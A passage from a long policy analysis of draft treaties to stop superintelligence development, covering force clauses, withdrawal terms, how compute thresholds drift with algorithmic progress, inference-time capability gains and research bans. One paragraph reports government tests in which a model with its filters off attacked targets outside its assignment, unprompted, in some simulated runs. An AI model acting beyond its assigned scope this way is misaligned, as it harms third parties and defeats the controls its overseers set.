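Article XII allows a party to act against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop ASI or is about to start. The permitted measures include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of large chip clusters and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A party should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, except "in emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Scher and colleagues fear that ASI could arrive quickly and with little warning, so a government could describe almost any case as time-sensitive.

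The acting government must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It may not annex territory, change the other country's regime or take its resources. It should limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the other side has verifiably given up its chips, or when it decides that the threat is over. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

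A single government can attack without prior approval. It judges for itself whether its evidence is credible, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. If the United States or China carried out the attack, it could veto a finding that the attack was unnecessary or disproportionate. It might also be able to block the certificate that ends the operation, because the draft doesn't specify which part of the coalition issues the certificate.

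Most treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues mention it because they think that a clear threat deters better, and because writing it down allows them to add limits. They give several precedents:

- Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel
- the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025
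- the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspectors

These examples show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes in weaker ones, but they offer little guidance on what would happen if one nuclear power bombed another's data centre. Article XII would oblige the United States and China not to retaliate for a "measured" strike by the other, and neither promise is easy to believe. The force clause is more credible against a small state or a company, but the main risk there is that the two founding members would use it too readily.

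### Would the force clause be legal?

The UN Charter forbids its members to use force against one another. The two main exceptions are action that the Security Council authorises and self-defence under Article 51. The draft relies mainly on Article 51, but that article preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack.

Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack on it is imminent, although others reject even that. Article XII of the draft goes further by applying the imminence test to the start of "activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI", which might come months or years before any harm. Scher and colleagues call strikes under this article pre-emptive, but lawyers usually call an attack on a more distant threat preventive, and the case for its legality is much weaker. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi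 reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter.

The argument for an exception depends on how dangerous ASI is. If building one anywhere would probably kill everyone, a government that waited for an attack would have no chance to defend itself. The argument fails if the accused government's project was harmless or could have been stopped later. Governments disagree about these facts, and each could apply the same reasoning to any technology it feared. A state that accepted Article XII would have to trust other states to judge the danger as it did.

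The draft could at least follow Article 51 of the UN Charter more closely. The Charter requires a state acting in self-defence to report immediately to the Security Council, whereas Article XII of the draft requires only a public statement, which the state may delay for security reasons. The Charter also allows self-defence only until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, a limit that Article XII lacks.

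Article XII is legally weaker still when applied to outsiders. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The parties can refuse to sell chips to outsiders, because that restricts only what they do themselves. They cannot impose a duty on an outsider not to build ASI, or waive its right not to be attacked. Article XII would therefore only stop the other parties from objecting to a strike on a non-party, without making the strike lawful.

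Parties, unlike other countries, would have agreed to the clause, but a court might not accept their consent as enough, because Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. The African Union's founding treaty is a closer precedent than the draft's own. Its members agreed in advance that the Union may intervene in a member state in cases such as genocide, but an assembly of all their leaders must make the decision, whereas the MIRI draft lets one government decide alone.

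The Security Council offers the safest legal route to enforcement, because its decisions bind every UN member and it can authorise force. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions it imposed on North Korea after the 2006 nuclear test to show that a state can still be punished after leaving a treaty. North Korea had to comply under the UN Charter, even though it had left the treaty. If the United States and China both wanted to stop an outsider's project, Russia, Britain or France could still veto the decision, which gives the founding members a reason to bring them into the agreement early. The Council would be no help against any of these five countries, since each could veto action against itself.

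### Leaving the agreement

A state that wanted to build ASI might withdraw from the treaty. Finke's survey shows that treaties differ a good deal in how hard they make withdrawal. The last three rows of the table give the terms in the AI drafts and in Finke's recommendation.

| Agreement | Notice | Conditions | What has happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | None after a minimum period | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
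| New START (2010) | Three months | Extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation, and the treaty later expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year | Not in the first three years | The United States left, returned and gave notice again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | One year | Extraordinary events, and no exit during a war | Nobody has left |
| Compute-cap treaty (draft) | Six months | A statement of extraordinary events | |
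| Finke's agreement (proposal) | Four months | Extraordinary events | |
| MIRI draft | One year | Extraordinary events, and the loss of large chip clusters | |

Extraordinary-events clauses do little to restrain a determined government, because it decides for itself whether the events are serious enough. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted defences against nuclear missiles for thirty years. North Korea gave notice under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced its departure again in 2003. Many governments still don't recognise that withdrawal. (Finke gives the treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X sets three.) Finke rates these clauses highly for protecting sovereignty and poorly for accuracy, since a state may leave whether or not AI has become safer.

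The MIRI draft is meant to make leaving useless as well as slow. A departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment, under the supervision of the technical body and Council members. If it later seemed to be working toward ASI, it would still face Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these measures go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Under the compute-cap treaty, by contrast, a state could keep all its chips and start a banned training run as soon as its six months were over.

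The rules would be difficult to apply to a founding member that withdrew. The United States would remain on the Council during its year of notice, and because the draft does not suspend its veto, it could reject every proposal for where its own chips should go. After it left, China would be the only member and could make any decision alone. Negotiators should at least suspend a departing member's vote on its own case and specify who would replace that member.

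A government that expected to lose its chips by leaving might stay and cheat instead, or announce that it was leaving and refuse to hand anything over. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea. Besides the shut-off switches described earlier, they suggest chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If a state left, the others could stop approving its chips rather than having to seize them, but manufacturers would have to build in this feature beforehand.

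Finke's notice period for withdrawal is four months, a third as long as MIRI's, because the two plans deal differently with outsiders. Finke assumes that members could not stop a non-member from catching up, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so. MIRI expects the coalition to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, so it can ask members to wait longer before leaving. Four months is shorter than usual, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements, according to Finke.

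The plans also differ in what happens when governments fail to agree. The fixed period in Finke's agreement would last five years. If the members could not then agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse the extension. The MIRI draft has no end date, and changing its limits permanently takes the consent of both founding members. Either of them could refuse every proposal to raise the limits, even after the danger had passed.

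## How quickly does a limit on training compute go out of date?

The Council would probably have to lower the limits in the MIRI draft long before either founding member had a reason to raise them. Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so every government could obey the ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP while the permitted models became as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent.

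How soon that would happen depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates differ widely. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues assumed that the computing needed falls to a third each year. A month later, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) thought a fall to a twentieth was more likely. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year in *The Closing Window* (2026).

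### The limits in the drafts

Five of the published texts contain figures. Those for the three prose proposals come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Text | Ban on training runs above | Lower line | Limits on computing speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹, for safeguards | None |
| MIRI draft (2025) | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²², for approval and monitoring | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
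| *Building the Pause Button* (2025) | 10²⁵ | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, for a licence | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵, for a licence | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, licence above 10¹⁸ |

A speed limit gives governments time to notice a forbidden run. At the 16-bit speed given for an H100 in the MIRI draft, the two speed limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 chips. At the lower limit, which is about the speed of the hidden 10,000-chip site considered earlier, a developer would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. At Aguirre's higher limit, the same run would take 116 days.

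Limits on computing speed also go out of date. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third in a year, a cluster that would have taken three years to reach that capability would take only one.

### Two kinds of drift

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. If that continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much computing as they use now. This growth mainly affects the high limits. A developer whose largest run used 10²⁶ FLOP would reach the 10²⁷ ban after

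log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.4 years, or 17 months.

A compute limit set well above current training runs restricts no one at first, which makes it easier for companies to accept. But if negotiations took longer than 17 months, some companies would already have models above the limit when governments signed. Governments would then have to either outlaw those models, as the compute-cap treaty does, or allow people to keep using them, as the MIRI draft does.

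Algorithmic progress affects both low and high limits. Barnett explains that a training limit works only if developers need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models and if the models they can train below the limit are not dangerous. Better algorithms undermine both conditions, because they let developers train more capable models within the limit and use small, unmonitored clusters for work that used to need large ones.

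Article III of Miotti's compute-cap treaty states that dangerous AI "will require fewer computing resources over time", because of better algorithms and other improvements such as new ways of prompting a model. The treaty provides for yearly reviews, but at the rates Barnett cites, the computing needed could fall by a factor of 3 to 60 between one review and the next.

A ban on large training runs would stop the growth in computing but not algorithmic progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates their combined growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending on it and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to about tenfold a year. A developer already at the legal limit could not use better hardware or higher spending to do a larger training run, but better algorithms would still improve its models as if its computing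 tripled every year.

### A formula for the drift

Let *r* be the factor by which the computing needed for a given capability falls each year. If *r* is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP next year will achieve what 3 × 10²⁴ achieves now, and a run in two years' time will achieve what 9 × 10²⁴ achieves now. In general, after *t* years a fixed limit *T* allows what

*r*ᵗ × *T*

allowed at the start. To keep the limit at the same level of capability, governments would have to lower it to *T* ÷ *r*ᵗ. The time before it reaches some lower figure *M* is

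*t* = log(*T* ÷ *M*) ÷ log *r*.

The table applies this to the MIRI draft's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The third column shows how long the threshold would take to fall to 10²² FLOP, where the draft now begins monitoring. The last column does the same for the largest group of chips that may stay unmonitored, since Scher and colleagues expect that this limit will have to shrink at the same rate.

| Yearly rate *r* | What a 10²⁴ limit allows after one year, in starting terms | Years until the ban must fall to 10²² | Years until the 16-chip limit must fall to one H100 |
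| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 16× | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If the ban threshold fell to 10²² FLOP and the monitoring threshold stayed where it was, every training run would be either illegal or unchecked, with no supervised category in between. The monitoring threshold would therefore have to fall too, to 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s can reach that in less than two hours.

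Long before that, inspectors would be looking for clusters far too small for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues think widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor people's home computers and consider it morally undesirable to try.

Some of this drift has already happened, because the MIRI draft's figures reflect the state of AI in August 2025, fourteen months ago. At 3× a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would now achieve what 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved then, so a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 could already be trained without breaking the ban. At 10× a year, the same run would achieve what about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieved then.

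The drafters set the limit below the level at which they expected AI to become dangerous, leaving a buffer for better algorithms. Each factor of ten in that buffer lasts 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, but only about seven months if it grows 60×. The size of the buffer is unknown because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need.

### Where the yearly rates come from

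The lowest figure, 3×, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which studied the pre-training of language models between 2012 and 2023. It left out post-training, which has since become much more important. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists the figure alongside two similar ones, but neither confirms the rate for training. One is a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the other is an estimate of about 3× by Gundlach and others for the cost of running models.

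The 6× figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). AI benchmarks are standard tests that go out of date quickly because models soon reach nearly full marks. To compare old and new models, the researchers combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then used a statistical model to give each AI model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty.

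They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing. Their equation was

*C* = *k* × log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the computing used to train it and *b* is the quality of its algorithms and data. The term *k* is the gain in capability that comes from extra computing alone. It is hard to estimate, because researchers need models that developers built in the same way at different sizes. Scher points out that the main estimate of *k* rests on only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama series. Small errors in *k* matter a great deal: halving it would at least square the yearly rate, turning 6× into 36× or more.

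Scher preferred a simpler method, which takes a level of performance on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and records the least compute anyone had used to reach it by each date. The slope of the line through those records is the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that level falls. Scher repeated this for levels five points apart, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60×.

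Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it, though it took roughly a tenth of the computing to train, about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, Alibaba could not have trained the older model, but it could have trained the newer one with the inspectors' approval.

The individual slopes vary too much for the averages to be reliable. The rate was about 2× a year at one level of performance and about 30,000× at another. The second result depended partly on Grok 3, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of computing. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which by Scher's estimate reached the same level with much less computing, a larger drop than a week of improvements to algorithms could explain.

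A critic who commented on the post thought that Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1-405B, explained most of the high result. Scher removed both and repeated the calculation. The weighted average fell to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the original objection had been wrong but still thought the method exaggerated progress, for reasons that are harder to test:

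- Developers increasingly tune models to do well on well-known benchmarks.
- Benchmark questions leak into training data over time.
- Newer "reasoning" models do more computing each time they answer a question, and the training figures leave this out.

Even so, Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. Scher forecast that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using about 1.9 × 10²³. The critic forecast 3 × 10²³, a thirteenfold reduction in a year. Scher expected the mix of benchmarks in the index to change, so a fair check would need the 2025 version of the index. Both forecasts were well below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

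The newest overall estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), where Anson Ho's best guess is 10× a year for all training, including post-training. This is a personal judgement based on the published studies, and Ho warns that it might change from one day to the next. None of the titles listed since then on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, which runs to September 2026, suggests a newer yearly rate.

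| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly rate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho (2026) | Judgement covering all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher (2025) | Least computing to match an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200×, around an overall view of 20× |

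The studies' ranges overlap so much that they don't really contradict one another. The studies also share a weakness, which is that researchers have to estimate how much computing companies used because companies seldom publish it. Ho reports a more serious criticism of the 2024 paper, made by Parker Whitfill. The paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, and without that assumption progress might be as much as nine times slower.

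The right estimate for a treaty also depends on what developers are trying to do. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers learn to match an earlier model with less computing. Catching up is easier than making the first model of its kind, partly because developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computing.

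Since the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, developers could use them as teachers for runs below the limit. Progress would then be fast up to the level of the best model available when the agreement began. Beyond that level, developers would have no stronger model to learn from and would have to find better methods themselves. The high estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to how soon small runs could match today's best models, but a poor guide to how soon they could surpass them.

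A negotiator who had to choose one planning figure today should choose something near 10× a year rather than the draft's 3×. If progress turned out to be slower, the parties would have tightened the limit sooner than necessary, which would hold back some medical and commercial AI. If they planned for 3× and progress was 10×, the ban threshold would be more than ten times too high after two years, which is a much worse mistake for anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger.

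### Before and after signature

An unsigned draft does not restrict research, so its compute limit goes out of date as fast as open research advances. If algorithms become 10× more efficient each year, each month of delay makes a fixed limit about 21 per cent looser. Negotiators could correct the number on the day they signed, but they could not withdraw methods that researchers had published by then. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse.

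A signed agreement that restricted research should go out of date more slowly. If the restrictions cut the rate from 10× to 2× a year, the ban would take about 6.6 years to fall to the 10²² line instead of two. The 2× is an illustration, because nobody has measured how far such rules would slow AI research. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Fairly few people can advance the field, which makes enforcement easier, but some of them might move to countries that refused to cooperate.

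The MIRI draft also has a narrower rule that would slow how quickly its compute limit goes out of date. The technical body would keep a list of approved AI techniques, and developers could use only those in training runs above 10²² FLOP. Anyone who discovered a much more efficient method could not use it in a run that size until the body approved it. The body could also leave distillation off the list. Smaller runs would need no approval, so new methods would spread there first.

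The ban on large runs might slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that growth in computing may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, because some methods save more computing in larger training runs. In their comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the design it replaced, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most progress depends on scale in this way, stopping the growth in computing would prevent much of it.

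Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also supports this. In it, a team from the University of Chicago reviews past discoveries and reports that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and test. If so, researchers who could not run large experiments would struggle to tell which ideas worked.

This evidence is suggestive but weak. The transformer experiments used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³, 100,000 times more than their largest experiment. Ho also thinks much of the measured progress comes from better training data, which may not need larger runs. Capabilities improved in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute had grown little. Existing models could also keep producing training data under the MIRI draft.

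Negotiators therefore shouldn't count on a compute cap to slow research by itself, or on research to progress at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues note that progress at exactly 3× a year would give plenty of warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a single discovery as important as the transformer might come with little warning. An automatic yearly reduction in the limit would handle steady progress but not a sudden jump.

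### Thresholds in law

Governments have chosen higher figures than most treaty drafters. The American executive order of 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and California's frontier AI law uses the same figure. The EU chose 10²⁵. These thresholds can go out of date if too many ordinary models come to exceed them, or if models as capable as the original targets fall below them.

The American figure had little time to do either, because the order lasted only fifteen months. If the compute used in the largest training runs followed its usual trend, it grew about 7.5-fold in that time.

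The EU's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP has lasted longer. GPT-4 became the first model above it in March 2023, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Counts of models above 10²⁶ FLOP are much less reliable, because outsiders have to estimate the training compute of most of the largest commercial models.

Meanwhile, the models that legislators had in mind have come to take less compute to train. A model that needed 10²⁵ FLOP when the EU AI Act took effect in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10²³ today if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, or about 7 × 10²² if it fell by a factor of 10. A developer could now train such a model and stay far below the EU's threshold.

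A regulator could deal with the growing number of models by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of it. The threshold would then still pick out the leading developers as runs got larger. This would suit a law meant to supervise them, but it would not work for a ban, because each new largest run would raise the limit.

### A filter or a ban

Researchers were already arguing about these weaknesses in 2024, when Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defended training compute as a first filter. A regulator could use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then test those models before deciding what their developers must do. Regulators can apply the filter early because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it.

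Two months later Hooker argued that compute thresholds were likely to fail. She objected that the relationship between compute and risk is changing, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

Later evidence has strengthened Hooker's case against fixed limits. Estimates of algorithmic progress have risen since 2024, and developers have found ways to improve models with little extra training compute. Barnett, who supports a ban, concedes that nobody knows before training what a system will be able to do. But Barnett argues that this uncertainty is a reason for governments to act early and set cautious limits, because they may not find out that a dangerous level has been passed until afterwards.

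Heim and Koessler's defence of compute limits as a filter also covers only part of what the treaty drafts do. A filter can be wrong quite often without doing much harm, because the regulator examines each model it selects and can let the safe ones go. The MIRI draft uses its 10²² line as a filter, above which inspectors look at the code and data. Its 10²⁴ line is a ban, so the developer of a harmless model above it must get an exemption or give up the project. To defend the ban, a drafter has to argue that no better measure exists before training and that allowing a dangerous model is much worse than losing a harmless one, and Scher and colleagues argue both.

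The lower line could help governments keep the ban up to date. The technical body would supervise every declared run between the two lines, so it would know exactly how much computing went into each model, a figure outside researchers usually have to guess. It could also test the finished models. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP began to match those that had needed 10²⁴ when the agreement took effect, the technical body could measure the change directly and propose lowering the ban's limit. However, it would not see runs below 10²² FLOP, and a government or company that had found a much better method would have good reason to keep its runs that small.

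## Which other provisions fail when AI is built or used differently?

Officials could keep lowering the training cap and still lose control of AI development, because much of a draft agreement depends on assumptions that the cap doesn't address. The drafters assume that capability comes mainly from large training runs, that no model already in use is dangerous, that humans do AI research, that a large run needs a single site and that a few companies make the chips. Events in 2025 and 2026 have weakened some of these assumptions much more than others. When one fails, negotiators may only need to change a number or add a clause. In the worst cases, they need to redesign the agreement by changing what it controls or how compliance is checked.

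### Capability from large training runs

Every draft that includes numerical limits applies its main ban to training. Article IV of the MIRI draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and the post-training of older models at 10²³ FLOP, but it doesn't limit the computing used to run a model. That makes sense if training determines most of what a model can do.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that this premise no longer holds for the most advanced systems. A model can do more computing for each question by writing out longer reasoning, or by answering many times and keeping the best answer. Developers can give a modest model tools, a memory and software that lets it work in steps. They can also compress abilities that used to need a data centre into small models that run on consumer hardware. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers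 in one pass might take only 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in a model that does much more computing for each answer.

Data on how companies use their chips are weaker evidence. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) puts the ratio of training to inference at about 1:4 and expects inference's share to grow. But a chatbot that answers millions of simple questions also uses inference, so the ratio shows where chips are busy, which may not be where new abilities come from. The paper's more useful point is that post-training a model to benefit from long reasoning can take very little extra computing. Developers might therefore improve an older model a good deal without coming near the draft's 10²³ limit.

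OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides a sharper test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it can see of its earlier work. The same model, with no further training, scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features.

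A training cap does not capture that difference, because a harness changes none of the model's parameters. The MIRI draft's research rules barely cover it either. Article II excludes prompting, and any other method that doesn't change the parameters, from its definition of frontier methods, and Article VIII lists only better training methods as restricted research. Yet Scher and colleagues' commentary on Article VIII says the ban would need to cover advances in inference too. Article XIII has a similar gap. The commentary warns that a new way of prompting could make an old model much more capable, but the article lets the technical body test only models that developers train under the agreement, which on a plain reading excludes the old ones.

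Training still matters because, at least on this benchmark, better models accounted for more of the rise than the special harness did. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.5 per cent in the spring of 2026, and the foundation treats Astra's 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. Heavy inference also needs chips, and the MIRI draft would already have moved most of them into monitored facilities.

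A few extra clauses would probably be enough here. Article XIII could cover existing models and require testers to use the best software available, since poor software could make a model look much weaker than it is. Article VIII could list inference methods. The post-training cap may also need to be lower. With these changes, officials would learn that an old model had become more capable, but they wouldn't gain any power over its use.

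### Models already in use

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed dangerous enough to need controls. In a talk that month, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) said that banning training while allowing other uses suits a world where nobody has trained a dangerous model. If somebody has, the treaty must ban a different set of activities.

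OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its safety framework. Seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers two days after the announcement. It planned to give only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

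"Critical" is OpenAI's own label, but there is some independent evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2 per cent of runs, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent. The tests were all simulated, and customers get a version with the filters on.

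The draft's premise that governments can safely leave existing models alone may still hold for the dangers that Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent, since these results don't show that Astra could build ASI or destroy humanity. The results undermine the premise for other dangers, because Astra's safety now depends partly on filters that its developer controls.

The MIRI draft doesn't require a developer to keep such filters. No article clearly stops a company from publishing the parameters of a model it trained before the agreement, after which anyone could remove the safeguards. Article II defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that raise the risk of ASI, so a government's use of Astra to attack hospitals might not give other states grounds for a challenge inspection. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the training limits, the size of a covered cluster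 and the boundaries of banned research, but cannot order anyone to switch off a model. Article XV comes closest to such a power by requiring a state that leaves the agreement to give up its ability to deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, but states that stay may go on using them.

Negotiators could fix part of this with clauses that forbid the release of parameters for listed models and require developers to maintain safeguards. They could also add to the articles the promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks, which appears only in MIRI's outline of earlier stages. The compute-cap treaty's ban on possessing and using models above its cap looks more practical for Astra than for models that people have already downloaded. Astra runs on servers that OpenAI and large cloud companies control, so a government could have it withdrawn. This suggests limiting a ban on use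 to models whose parameters are still secret, but none of the drafts contains such a ban.

Checking what a government does with a model that it is allowed to run is a much harder problem. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen already have commercial technology in production. The rating means only that the technology exists, and it holds up against cooperative companies and users of low or medium ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, can also remove the controls inside a model, though those on the surrounding platform may survive. (A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious on two.)

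Methods designed for training, such as identity checks, don't carry over easily to models in use. A cloud company can investigate a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but requests to a running model are small, numerous and often come from other programs. Monitoring each one would intrude on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run. Checks at the point of sale would also miss a developer's internal use of its own models.

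Scher and colleagues say that showing nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than showing that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, and that the second task might become impossible as models improve. Rivals who distrust each other therefore need a new design for controls on use. Inspectors would need a way to learn what a military data centre was asking its models to do without reading the military's secrets, and Article VII doesn't provide one. A less ambitious agreement might cover only commercial services, where existing controls work better, but that would leave out the users Washington and Beijing fear most.

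### Checking a ban on research

Article VIII restricts four main kinds of work: better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities or evade the limits, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A division of the technical body decides which work the parties must ban and which they need only monitor. To check compliance, Article IX suggests interviews by American and Chinese officials, records of where researchers are employed, and resident auditors in high-risk organisations. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website would have an international agency conduct the interviews and audits, and would track researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

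This would be possible only if the number of relevant people were small. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in papers and announcements for six leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They raised the figure to about 5,000 to account for companies such as Anthropic that don't publish comparable lists.

| Group | Estimated size |
| --- | --- |
| People critical to building the most advanced models | Hundreds |
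| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 covers only the first part of Article VIII. The bans on chip research cover many more workers, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individual employees. Some banned work could also escape notice, such as a new approach to AI that didn't use machine learning, because it might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Scher told the seminar that verifying the research ban was one of the plan's weak points, even when people do the research.

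The United States could also sign the agreement and then see its own courts strike down the law that enforced Article VIII. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and Scher and colleagues treat this as a precedent. But nobody knows whether such secrecy is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A 1990s dispute over publishing encryption software also ended without a binding national ruling.

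AI agents now do some of this research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed that the company had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still direct it and set the priorities. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human help, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

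An outside test gives more reason for caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and others (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two papers are a small sample, but the result fits OpenAI's account of an assistant that still needs a researcher to judge its work.

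On this evidence, interviews can still work for now, because research projects still need people who know the projects' purpose. That might change as agents do more of the work. If agents took over 26 per cent of it and companies cut their staff to match, the 5,000 researchers would fall to roughly 3,700, and at 90 per cent to roughly 500. Officials could interview 500 people more thoroughly, but a secret project would need fewer participants and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. The remaining researchers might also know less about what the agents had found.

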